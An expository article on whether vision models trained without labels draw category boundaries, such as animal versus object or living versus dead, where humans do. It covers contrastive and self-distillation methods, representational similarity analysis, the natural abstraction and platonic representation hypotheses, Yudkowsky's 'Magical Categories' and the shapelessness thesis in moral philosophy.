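# How categories learned without labels differ from human ones at morally important boundaries

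## Learning without labels, and the boundaries in question

Most image classifiers learn from labels. People sort photographs under names such as "cow" or "coffee mug", and a neural network adjusts its internal settings until it reproduces the sorting. A label-free model, also called unsupervised or self-supervised, gets only the photographs, without names or any indication of which ones show the same kind of thing. Yet after training, the model usually represents two cows as more alike than a cow and a mug. Across everyday objects, its groupings often resemble human ones, at least for broad categories.

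For most categories, such as mugs and cups, a disagreement between a model and people would be harmless. A *morally loaded boundary* is a category boundary where the side something is placed on changes how people ought to treat it. The line between animals and objects is one, since a cow can suffer and a mug cannot. Others separate people from pictures of people, humans from non-humans, the living from the dead, and children from adults. Mistakes in opposite directions at these boundaries are rarely equally serious. Someone who mistakes a cow-shaped mug for a cow wastes a little concern, but someone who mistakes a cow for an object may harm it without concern. An ordinary accuracy score counts both mistakes equally.

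### How training works without labels

A vision model represents each image as an *embedding*, a list of numbers (2,048 in the widely used ResNet-50 network). Similar images get nearby embeddings, and the training task determines which images count as similar. Without labels, the designers have to build that task from the images themselves.

Contrastive learning does so by matching. The best-known simple version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. The training program draws a batch of N photographs and makes two distorted copies, or views, of each: it crops a random patch, resizes it, shifts the colours and blurs the result. The network embeds all 2N views, and for each view it has to pick out the one other view that came from the same photograph. For views *i* and *j* of one photograph,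 the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here *z* is the embedding of a view and sim is *cosine similarity*, the sum of the products of two embeddings' matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The numerator measures how similar a view is to its true partner, and the denominator adds up the same measure over every other view in the batch, including the partner. The fraction is therefore the partner's share of the total similarity, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one. The temperature τ sets how much the most similar non-partner views count. With τ at 0.5, a partner at similarity 0.9 and a single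 non-partner view at 0.1, the partner's share is 0.83 and the loss is 0.18. If the non-partner view's similarity rises to 0.9, the loss rises to 0.69.

This formula contains no categories. The loss pushes apart images of two different cows in the same batch exactly as it pushes apart images of a cow and a mug. The cows' representations still end up close together, presumably because a network of limited size does best by reusing the same features for both. Human judgment enters through the choice of distortions, which determines what the model should ignore. Chen and colleagues found that this choice matters a great deal. Crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so a network trained with cropping alone can match views by colour and learn little else.

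Clustering methods compare images with a set of reference points. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) introduced SwAV, which calls these points "prototypes" and adjusts them during training along with the network. Each view of an image gets a code that records how strongly it belongs to each prototype, and the network learns to predict the code of one view from the embedding of the other. Giving every image the same code would make this task trivial, so SwAV forces each batch to spread equally over the prototypes. The prototypes are the nearest thing to categories in label-free training. But the designers choose how many there are (about 3,000 in the original experiments), and the equal split does not reflect how common different things are in the world.

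Self-distillation learns without contrasting each image with other images. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a self-distillation method that uses two networks of identical design. The "student" receives all the crops of an image, large and small, and the "teacher" receives only the large ones. Each network outputs a probability distribution over a set of unnamed slots, and training pushes the student's distribution towards the one the teacher gives for a different crop. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. Centring the teacher's output prevents any one slot from dominating, and sharpening it prevents the distribution from going flat. Together, these corrections stop the networks from giving the same output for every image.

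DINO's attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the output, trace the outlines of objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of this family of methods, gives their overlap with human-drawn outlines as 45.9 out of 100, against 27.3 for a comparable network trained with labels. Finding where a cow ends and the grass begins is a different task from assigning the cow to a category.

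In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a network by masked-image prediction. They hid a random 75% of the patches in each image, and the network learned to fill in the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between predicted and true pixel values over the hidden patches. It doesn't compare different images, so any grouping of images is a by-product of learning to fill in the pixels.

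Large recent models combine these tasks. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters with DINO's objective, a masked-patch objective and SwAV's method of assigning codes. They selected 1.689 billion images by automatic clustering from a pool of about 17 billion Instagram images, retrieved more that resembled chosen reference datasets, and drew one training batch in ten purely from ImageNet-1k, a collection that people assembled under 1,000 category names. Even when the names aren't used in training, those categories have shaped which images the model sees. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images Without Supervision*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) instead ran SwAV on a billion random, unfiltered Instagram pictures, but even those reflect what people find worth photographing. "Label-free" therefore describes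 the training signal, and a label-free model can still depend a good deal on human sorting.

### Models that learn from labels or captions

Much of the evidence about morally loaded boundaries comes from models that don't meet this definition. An ImageNet classifier, for example, is trained on human category names. CLIP is easier to mistake for a label-free model because Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it with a contrastive loss much like SimCLR's, except that the matching pair is an image and its caption. They gathered 400 million pairs using 500,000 search queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and the concepts listed in WordNet, a lexical database. Human categories thus shape both the choice of images and the training signal. Radford and colleagues also note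 that earlier researchers had described similar methods as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised, so the term a study uses for its model doesn't establish whether the model learned without labels.

If CLIP draws a boundary where people do, language may be the reason, so the result doesn't show what a model trained without captions would do. If CLIP gets the boundary wrong, the captions may have introduced the error, and a label-free model might avoid it. Labels can introduce errors too. A classifier is rewarded for answering "mug" whatever the mug looks like, which trains it to ignore a cow's face on the side. Such failures show that access to human words does not guarantee human boundaries. Beyond that, a result on a supervised or caption-trained model gives only a hypothesis about label-free ones.

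Testing the hypothesis requires a comparison in which only the labels change. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) came close in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*. They compared ResNet networks trained on ImageNet images with labels, with SimCLR alone, and with SimCLR followed by labels. They found that adding labels after SimCLR raised the object-by-object match with human judgments above chance.

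### Reading categories out of an embedding

Embeddings have no category names, so researchers have to infer a model's categories from the distances between embeddings. For example, a toy model might give each image two numbers, one for animal-like shape and one for the parts of a drinking vessel. A cow is (5, 0), a mug is (0, 5) and a cow-shaped mug is (3, 4). Each embedding has length 5, so the cosine similarity of the cow and the cow-shaped mug is (5×3 + 0×4)/(5×5) = 0.6. Subtracting this from 1 gives a dissimilarity of 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the two mugs and 1.0 for the cow and the plain mug.

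| Pair | Toy model | If the lookalike counts as an animal | If the lookalike counts as an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow and mug | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cow and cow-shaped mug | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Mug and cow-shaped mug | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their tables of pairwise dissimilarities over the same items. The second system can be another model, a set of human judgments, a brain region or an idealised table like the two on the right. The toy model correlates at 0.28 with the table that counts the cow-shaped mug as an animal and at 0.69 with the table that counts it as an object, so its boundary puts the mug with the other mugs. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) used this design in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, with 99 images instead of three: 33 animals, 33 objects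 and 33 objects made to look like animals. The standard label-trained network they tested matched the object table more closely, whereas human visual cortex matches the animal table more closely.

A model can get a good RSA score and still place a boundary badly. The score is a correlation over all pairs of objects at once, and Takahashi and colleagues point out that a model which captures only broad differences, such as animals against vehicles, can score about as well as one that also captures the differences between species. The problem is worse for rare and important cases, because they account for few of the pairs. The 1,854 objects in their study form 1,717,731 pairs. If a model misplaced ten of those objects completely, the error would affect 18,485 pairs, about 1% of the total, and the correlation would hardly change.

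Researchers can use *clustering* to test a model, rather than train it, by finding which groups its embeddings form on their own. An algorithm merges nearby embeddings step by step, and the researchers compare the resulting groups with human categories. Takahashi and colleagues scored the overlap with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

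A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's embeddings. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. The experimenter supplies human labels to train it, so a successful probe shows that the embedding contains a distinction, but not that the model would group things that way unprompted. A nearest-neighbour test comes closer to showing this, because it classifies an image by the labels of the stored images around it and cannot give more weight to the useful numbers. In the DINO paper, Caron and colleagues report both tests on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained with labels scored 79.3% on each, while one trained with SimCLR scored 69.1% with a linear classifier and 60.7% with nearest neighbours. Some of the information in the SimCLR embedding apparently did not determine which images lay close together.

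*Zero-shot classification* needs a model that embeds text as well as images, such as CLIP. The experimenter writes a description of each category ("a photo of a cow"), and the model assigns the image to the category whose description fits best. Failures are hard to interpret because the fault may lie in the wording rather than the image embedding. Radford and colleagues found that on most datasets zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 percentage points lower than that of a linear classifier trained on the same model's features, so the image embedding often contains distinctions that the descriptions don't capture. One of their examples is "boxer", a class in a dataset of pets, which without context could equally mean an athlete.

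### Missing, outweighed or drawn elsewhere

When a model departs from people at some boundary, its embedding may not contain the distinction at all, in which case both linear and nonlinear probes perform at chance. Chen and colleagues added rotation to SimCLR's distortions and trained small nonlinear networks to recover how far each image had been turned. The networks were right 67.6% of the time when they used the embedding itself, but only 25.6% of the time when they used the output of the final stage, where the loss applies. Guessing gives 25%. That stage had lost the information because training rewarded it for treating rotated copies as the same. Cropping could in principle remove a morally important distinction in a similar way, such as the one between a person and a portrait, because a crop that cuts off the portrait's frame leaves only a face.

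A linear probe's failure to find a distinction does not by itself show that the model lacks it. Kaiming He and colleagues got 73.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe of their masked-image model, and 81.0% after retraining one of its 24 blocks. Some of that gain may be new learning, but the gap suggests that a model can represent distinctions that a weighted sum of its features cannot find.

A representation can also contain a distinction but give it little weight. If the toy model has a third number for the setting, 10 for a meadow and −10 for a kitchen, then a cow in a meadow is (5, 0, 10), a mug on a picnic blanket is (0, 5, 10) and a mug in a kitchen is (0, 5, −10). The picnic mug lies at a dissimilarity of 0.2 from the cow and 1.6 from the other mug. Clustering would put it with the cow, though a probe that reads only the first two numbers separates the cow from the mugs without error.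 A distinction is outweighed in this way when a probe detects it but clustering, nearest neighbours or RSA does not. RSA is suited to this test because its table of distances shows which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it de-emphasises, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. The difference between missing and outweighed distinctions matters a great deal in practice, because a developer can recover an outweighed one with a few labelled examples, whereas a missing one calls for different training.

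In the remaining case, the model separates the clear examples as people do but puts the doubtful ones on the opposite side from where people put them. Average scores will not reveal this, since clear examples dominate them. The test has to use borderline items, either with two rival reference tables, as Duyck and colleagues did, or with a probe that is trained only on cows and plain mugs and then tested on the cow-shaped mug. If the probe were also trained on labelled lookalikes, it might just reproduce the experimenter's labels.

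Some distinctions have no boundary that a model could find without labels. An embedding might order faces smoothly by apparent age, with no gap between children and adults. In that case, whoever sets the probe's threshold or the number of clusters creates the boundary.

### Which human boundary

People can draw a boundary in more than one place, because what they see at a glance can differ from what they judge on reflection. Whether a model's boundary differs from the human one therefore depends on which human boundary it is compared with. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people looked at animals, ordinary objects and objects that look like animals. The first responses to the lookalikes closely resembled those to animals. Signals that reflected what the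 things really were came later and were weaker. A model that groups a cow-shaped mug with other mugs therefore matches people's considered judgment but not their first impression.

Reflection does not always give a single answer either. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* separates five things that "animate" can mean: being alive, looking like an animal, being able to move, having agency and being unpredictable. For example, a tree is alive but does not look like an animal, while a wind-up mouse looks like an animal and moves but is not alive. Anyone testing whether a model has learned animacy needs to say which of these dimensions the test items vary, because all five vary together in most photographs of cows and mugs.

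Law and moral practice set a further standard, which can differ from both perception and reflection. Most legal systems class both animals and mugs as property, even where they forbid cruelty to animals. Most countries define adulthood by date of birth, so a seventeen-year-old who looks like a grown man is legally a child.

Nearly all the human data in this field record judgments made at a glance, or close to it. The similarity judgments that Takahashi and colleagues used come from 4.7 million trials in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. A model that matched those choices perfectly would capture people's first impressions of things but could still be wrong about how those things should be treated. Any model that learns from photographs alone, with or without labels, may be unable to learn the legal standard, because a photograph of a face does not show the person's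 date of birth.

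## Theoretical arguments for agreement and for divergence

People's category boundaries could come mainly from how the world is or mainly from what people care about. If people separate cows from horses because of facts about the animals, a model trained without labels has access to many of those facts and may well find the same groups. If people separate killing from letting die because of their values, a model that learns only from photographs has no obvious way to learn the same distinction. Two hypotheses about machine learning emphasize the role of the world, while an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and a thesis in moral philosophy emphasize the role of values.

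### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that many different learners will arrive at the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. Wentworth defines an abstraction as a summary of a thing that keeps only the information relevant far away from it. His 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* uses the example of a tree. The exact position of each molecule affects its surroundings, but noise swamps that effect within a short distance. Other information remains relevant far away, including whatever one tree reveals about trees elsewhere. A concept is a natural abstraction if it summarises all the information that remains relevant far away, and if the summary hardly changes with the choice of what counts as far away.

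In principle, a program could predict a forest by simulating every molecule, without using the concept of a tree. Real networks have far too little capacity for that, so Wentworth expects them to rely on summaries. As evidence, he cites networks trained only to predict, in which a single neuron or a simple combination of a few neurons responds to trees. This happens across various designs and datasets.

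*Natural Latents* (2025) gives the idea a mathematical form. A latent is a variable that a learner infers rather than observes, and a natural latent meets two conditions. *Mediation* means that the parts of a system are approximately independent of one another, given the latent. *Redundancy* means that a learner can recover the latent from any one part. In 1,000 tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, for example, the first 500 tosses carry no information about the last 500 once the bias is given, and either half is enough to estimate the bias to within about four percentage points. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent, but the result of the seventh toss is not, because a learner can't recover it from the other tosses.

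The central theorem concerns two agents that model the same data with different internal variables, called latents. Within the class of latents the theorem covers, the first agent can guarantee that its latent is expressible in terms of the second agent's if and only if the two conditions hold. The theorem is about translating concepts where natural latents exist. It does not establish which parts of the world have them, and that question is empirical.

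"Cow" plausibly meets the conditions in photographs, since either the head or the hooves are enough to identify the animal. "Alive" plausibly meets them for someone who can examine a body over several hours, because temperature, breathing and movement each show whether the person is alive. In a single photograph of a person lying still, perhaps no part of the image shows this, in which case the theorem would not apply. Wentworth accepts that abstractions depend on data in this way. A culture that has never encountered snow will probably have no concept of it, though he expects its members to recognise snow as a distinct thing as soon as they see some.

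### The things people value, and human values themselves

*Alignment By Default* extends the argument from trees to people. Wentworth argues that the concept "human" is natural in the same way as "tree", because it summarises what one human reveals about distant humans. Humans would then have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. On that basis he gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple internal representation of human values. If they did, he saw only a 10–20% chance that a second system, trained on data about what people want, would become aligned by using that representation. He put the chance of the whole route working at about 10%.

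Wentworth later said that the essay had blurred two claims. He endorses the claim that the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people value, are natural abstractions. He explained that the 70% estimate had covered this claim together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he raised the estimate to at least 85%. He is agnostic about whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction, and his doubt comes mainly from arguments that values differ widely between distant cultures.

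Only the claim about inputs bears on category boundaries. Someone who cares about animals needs a concept of an animal, and if Wentworth is right, a model trained without labels will probably have that concept too. This doesn't imply that the model will represent how much an animal's suffering matters, or that every boundary people care about matches a natural concept. For instance, a person's legal status changes on their eighteenth birthday, but very little else about them does.

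Values might also affect which concepts a mind has in the first place. Wentworth accepts that an alien that cared about nothing on Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree. But he thinks the alien could not have a slightly different concept instead, because no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to "tree" without being "tree". On this view, the available abstractions form an approximately discrete set that depends on the world rather than on anyone's values. Human concepts come from that set, so a developer could pick them out precisely without a detailed model of human values.

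One objection is that concepts should vary continuously. Software that reduces a picture of a dog to 100 colours will choose a slightly different palette if the dog, the camera angle or the measure of error changes. Wentworth replies that clustering algorithms also differ slightly but still agree on the big choices. Given data with six clear clusters, one algorithm may find all six and another may merge them into three or two, but they don't produce a continuous range of answers.

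This reply works for ordinary categories, but at a morally loaded boundary the slight differences may be the ones that matter. Suppose two clusters of images lie along a line, centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. One learner divides them at 5 and another at 5.2. They disagree on fewer than one in a million images drawn from the clusters, but they always disagree on an image at 5.1. Cow-shaped mugs can fall in such a gap because they are designed to resemble two kinds of thing. The big choices also matter, since a learner that merges six clusters into two might have no boundary between humans and other apes. And where the data have no gap, as may be the case with apparent age, the argument for a discrete set does not apply.

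### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that trained networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their reasons are that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and that networks tend towards the simplest solution that fits the data. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had embeddings more similar to one another.

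They also prove a result for an idealised contrastive learner, one that has to tell whether two observations *a* and *b* occurred close together in time. Up to a constant *c*, the best possible embedding *f* makes the similarity of two observations equal to their *pointwise mutual information*:

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

The fraction is the probability that *a* and *b* occur together, divided by what it would be if they were unrelated. If images, sentences and all other kinds of observation capture events in the world without loss, these probabilities are the same for every kind, so all learners reach the same similarities. To check this on real data, Huh and colleagues computed how often colours occur near one another in photographs. The resulting arrangement of colours roughly matched both human colour perception and the arrangement in language models.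 This is direct evidence that a method without labels can recover the similarities humans perceive, at least for colour.

Photographs and sentences do lose information, however. Huh and colleagues point out that no image conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that in such cases agreement is limited by how much information the two kinds of input share. The agreement they measured between vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also concede that researchers often try to build systems that perform like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

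Four studies from 2026 dispute what the evidence for convergence shows. Most of that evidence measures *neighbour overlap*, the share of an item's *k* nearest neighbours that two models have in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger models can score higher on similarity measures by chance, because their embeddings are longer and because researchers compare more layers and report the best match. They shuffled the pairing of images and captions to find the score that chance would produce, and corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are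 near each other, but not on how near they are.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested how fine-grained this agreement is. Huh and colleagues had looked for neighbours among 1,024 images and captions, where an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. With 15 million items, the overlap between a language model's nearest neighbours and those of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap held steady when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, which suggests that the models share broad categories. In one illustration, the vision model matches a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches it with one of the same make, regardless of pose. A vision model might similarly match a man with a statue in the same pose.

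Pairs of models that take the same type of input kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger collections. One of these pairs was DINOv2 and CLIP's image network, so a label-free and a caption-trained vision model can share a good deal of fine structure. Shared data may explain part of the overlap, and Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data should produce broad agreement between images and text.

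The other two studies disagree about structure at larger scales. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the items in each model's embedding into a single network with the shortest possible total length. More capable models shared more of these links, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match. The researchers infer that agreement about which things are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure largely repeats neighbour overlap. They also showed that the correction for chance can remove a trend, and in one family of language models it changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. They think the studies conflict because their criteria differ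 in strength, and that global convergence remains an open question.

The well-supported finding is that models tend to share broad categories. A model trained without labels will therefore probably separate animals from vehicles, at least roughly, but the finding provides little evidence about lookalikes and other doubtful cases at morally important boundaries. All these measures also compare models with one another rather than with people, so two models that both put a sleeping man next to a corpse would count as agreeing.

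### The molecular smiley face

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make intelligent machines love people. Developers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then use what those machines had learned as the basic emotional values of more complex machines. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, and that nobody should assume it would be designed too poorly to make "discriminations that are trivial to current humans".

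Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) answers that reply. A program can indeed easily tell a smiley face from a human one by comparing pixels, but deciding whether the smiley face counts as a smile is a different task. Yudkowsky imagines a training set with three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. A concept of "smile" can fit this set perfectly whether or not it includes molecular smiley faces. The number of candidate concepts is immense. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible images and 2 to the power of that number of ways to divide them in two. The learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some of the concepts that fit the data over others, determines which one it learns.

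Yudkowsky argues that people reject the molecular smiley face because they know what they want from the AI. Someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. The boundary of "smile" therefore depends on the purpose of the sorting, which can't be learned from the pictures alone.

The number of possible concepts is weaker evidence for divergence than it seems, because nearly all of them follow no pattern and networks don't learn concepts at random. Wentworth's hypothesis can be read as the claim that the biases of predictive learners, together with the structure of the world, reduce the candidates to a short list that includes the human concept. The smiley face isn't an especially hard case for that hypothesis, because faces and molecules differ in size, material and behaviour, and a learner with access to those differences should separate them.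 A model given only cropped and resized photographs has much less information for separating them, since an image doesn't record the size of what it shows.

### Ancient Greeks and Terri Schiavo

Yudkowsky's other example, the case of Terri Schiavo, doesn't depend on the number of concepts. Brain damage had left Schiavo, an American woman, in a vegetative state, and her family fought in court over whether to withdraw the tube feeding that kept her alive. Suppose an AI had learned to distinguish living from dead people using pictures from ancient Greece. Yudkowsky argues that nothing it had learned could settle whether ending her life support would be murder. No ancient Greek went on breathing with a brain so badly damaged, so the moral considerations her case raises would not affect how anyone sorted those pictures. Those considerations "cast no shadow on the training data", and no method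 of learning could recover them.

One possible answer comes from Wentworth, who takes the failure of a legal definition in a new situation as a sign that people are bad at defining their natural concepts, not that the concepts have changed. On that view, "alive" might already include or exclude Schiavo, regardless of the legal definitions. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument here, because a concept such as "alive" is natural because many properties occur together, and life support separates some of them. There are then at least two natural concepts, roughly a functioning body and a functioning mind, and no fact about bodies settles which one we should use to decide how to treat a patient.

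Yudkowsky's argument is about training on data that people have labelled, and part of it doesn't carry over to label-free learning. A label-free model has no "smile" category to get wrong and no labels whose accidental patterns it could learn. But label-free training only postpones the ambiguity about what a label refers to until someone names one of the model's groups. Yudkowsky retells a story, possibly a legend, about a network trained to detect camouflaged tanks for the US Army. The training photographs showed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny days, and the network learned to detect the weather. A label-free model might represent both tanks and weather, but if someone then used the same photographs to decide which of its features meant "tank", the weather would fit as well as the tanks.

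Without labels, a model is less likely to match human categories at boundaries that depend on values. Labels carry some information, however incomplete, about the values of the people who assigned them. Without labels, only the choice of photographs and the design of the training task can convey that information. The Schiavo argument applies in full because it concerns information missing from the data, regardless of how the model is trained. Newer photographs would help only a little. A model might learn to group patients on life support together, but that grouping wouldn't determine what anyone owes them. A model trained on text, by contrast, could learn what people think about such cases, because people have argued about them in writing.

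### Shapelessness

*Shapelessness in Context* (Väyrynen 2014) defines the *shapelessness thesis* in moral philosophy as the claim that no real similarity, described in non-evaluative terms, unites the things to which an evaluative term applies. If the thesis is right, even unlimited descriptive data may not be enough to learn some categories. Philosophers usually trace the thesis to John McDowell, who began from the widely held view that no two things differ in value unless they also differ in some descriptive respect. He pointed out in 1981 that this doesn't guarantee any descriptive pattern among the things to which an evaluative word applies. Mocking a child, starving a dog and hiding a letter may all be cruel, yet perhaps only someone who understands cruelty can see why they belong together.

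Distance between embeddings is a non-evaluative kind of similarity, so if the thesis is true, a model trained without labels could match an evaluative category only by luck. But many words at morally loaded boundaries, such as "animal", "corpse" and "child", are largely descriptive. "Murder" is evaluative, and so is "person" when it means someone with rights. The thesis therefore gives more reason to doubt that a model can learn how to treat things than to doubt that it can learn what they are.

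Accepting shapelessness has drawbacks. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) discusses "thick" concepts such as cruelty, which both describe and evaluate. She argues that anyone who thinks these concepts are irreducible has to accept shapelessness, and with it a radical form of particularism, the view that morality doesn't follow general principles. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) discusses an objection from Frank Jackson and his co-authors, who argue that shapelessness violates the platitude that whether a predicate applies to something depends on what that thing is like. Tsu offers a limited defence against this objection.

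Väyrynen replies that shapelessness, if it exists, isn't peculiar to values. He finds no direct argument for the thesis in the literature, since McDowell showed only that it is possible. Many non-evaluative terms may also be shapeless. The states that count as pain or belief, for example, may have nothing in common that non-psychological terms could capture. If models learn to apply some of these terms anyway, shapelessness alone can't prevent them from learning evaluative concepts.

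Väyrynen also notes that the thesis concerns what is possible in principle, so a descriptive pattern too complex for anyone to state would still refute it. Neural networks are good at finding such patterns. A network that reliably recognised new cases of cruelty from descriptive data would therefore be evidence against shapelessness. But if it had learned from human labels or text, human evaluations would have guided it, so its success wouldn't show that a label-free model could find the pattern.

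### Rare attributes

Even where a descriptive pattern exists, a model may gain very little by learning it. *Entropy* measures how uncertain an attribute is on average. For an attribute present in a fraction *p* of images, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If a model's loss is the average number of bits it needs to describe an image, encoding an attribute can reduce that loss by no more than the attribute's entropy. The entropy is 1 bit per image for an attribute that half of all images have, and about 0.00147 bits for one that 1 in 10,000 images has. The largest possible reduction from encoding the rare attribute is therefore about 1/680 of that from encoding the common one. Moral stakes don't affect the loss, so this limit is the same whether the rare attribute is an unusual teapot or a living person among shop mannequins.

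This reasoning puts an upper limit on the benefit of encoding an attribute but leaves out how much more the model must learn to encode it, which may be almost nothing. A model that has learned about skin, posture and plastic from common images may be able to tell a person from a mannequin without learning anything new. Small gains also add up over a large dataset. An attribute with this frequency would appear about 169,000 times among the 1.689 billion images in DINOv3's main collection.

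The limit also applies only to losses measured in bits, and vision models trained without labels mostly use other losses. The table compares three measures of how much an attribute matters.

| Measure | Present in half of images | Present in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, in bits per image | 1 | 0.0015 |
| Squared error removed per image, for a pixel difference of size 1 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
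| Pointwise mutual information when two views share the attribute, in bits | 1 | 13.3 |

A masked-image model minimises squared pixel error. Encoding an attribute reduces this error by *p*(1 − *p*) times the square of the difference the attribute makes to the pixels, where *p* is the share of images that have the attribute. If the rare attribute and the common one change the image equally, encoding the rare one reduces the error by 1/2,500 as much, but if the rare one makes 50 times the difference, the reductions are equal. The model therefore favours visually conspicuous attributes, which may have no moral importance.

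Contrastive models reverse the order. In the ideal learner that Huh and colleagues describe, similarity depends on how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict, so their overall frequency cancels out. If two views of one photograph always share an attribute, sharing a rare attribute makes them much more similar than sharing a common one. Real networks may fall short of this ideal for rare things, because training averages the loss over all images and errors on a few of them add little to that average.

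The entropy argument is strongest for attributes that nearly always occur together. Suppose that half of all images show something alive, and that being alive and looking like an animal coincide in all but 1 in 10,000 images. Being alive then has an entropy of 1 bit, but a model that already encodes animal appearance can gain at most 0.0015 bits by encoding life separately. If the two always coincided in the training data, the gain would be zero. Breathing and a working brain came close to this in ancient Greece, where neither lasted long without the other.

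## How closely label-free models match human object categories

Both hypotheses about the structure of the world predict that label-free models will group ordinary objects much as people do. Takahashi and colleagues cite studies from 2021 and 2022 in which modern label-free networks predict activity in the visual system as well as label-trained ones do, and sometimes better. In an earlier study, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) used RSA to compare 37 models of vision with activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a brain region that humans and monkeys use to recognise objects. They concluded that deep networks trained with labels might account for IT activity while unsupervised models did not. But several of the models they compared, such as SIFT and GIST, computed features that engineers had designed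 by hand, and the study came six years before SimCLR.

Takahashi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on ordinary categories. They compared models with people's judgments instead of their brain activity, and they tested broad and fine agreement separately.

### Human judgments of 1,854 objects

The judgments concern objects from the picture database *THINGS*. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) started with about 40,000 English words and two-word expressions that people had rated for concreteness. They kept nouns for things that can be photographed, then showed pictures to crowd workers and dropped the concepts that people did not name as expected. This left 1,854 concepts, including aardvarks and musical instruments, with at least 12 photographs of each.

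In the odd-one-out task, the similarity of two objects is the probability that people keep them together as the third object varies. People would nearly always keep a cow and a horse together when the third object is a mug, but less often when it is a donkey. The 4.7 million recorded choices cover less than 0.5% of the about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so Takahashi and colleagues fitted an embedding of up to 70 numbers per object that predicts the choices, and calculated the human distances from that.

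They compared these distances with those in 27 models:

- six networks trained with labels
- five label-free networks: three trained with SimCLR, one with SwAV's clustering method and one masked autoencoder
- the same five designs with labels added after label-free training
- eight versions of CLIP
- three untrained networks, as a baseline

### Matching objects without their names

In RSA, the researcher supplies the information about which object is which. Takahashi and colleagues also used a method that has to work this out, called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. It receives two tables of distances with the names removed and looks for the pairing of objects that makes the tables agree best. It minimises

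$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\, \Gamma_{ik}\, \Gamma_{jl}$$

where *D* holds the human distances, *D′* holds the model's distances, and Γ<sub>ik</sub> is the weight on pairing human object *i* with model object *k*. A pairing is good if objects that are far apart for people end up paired with objects that are equally far apart in the model.

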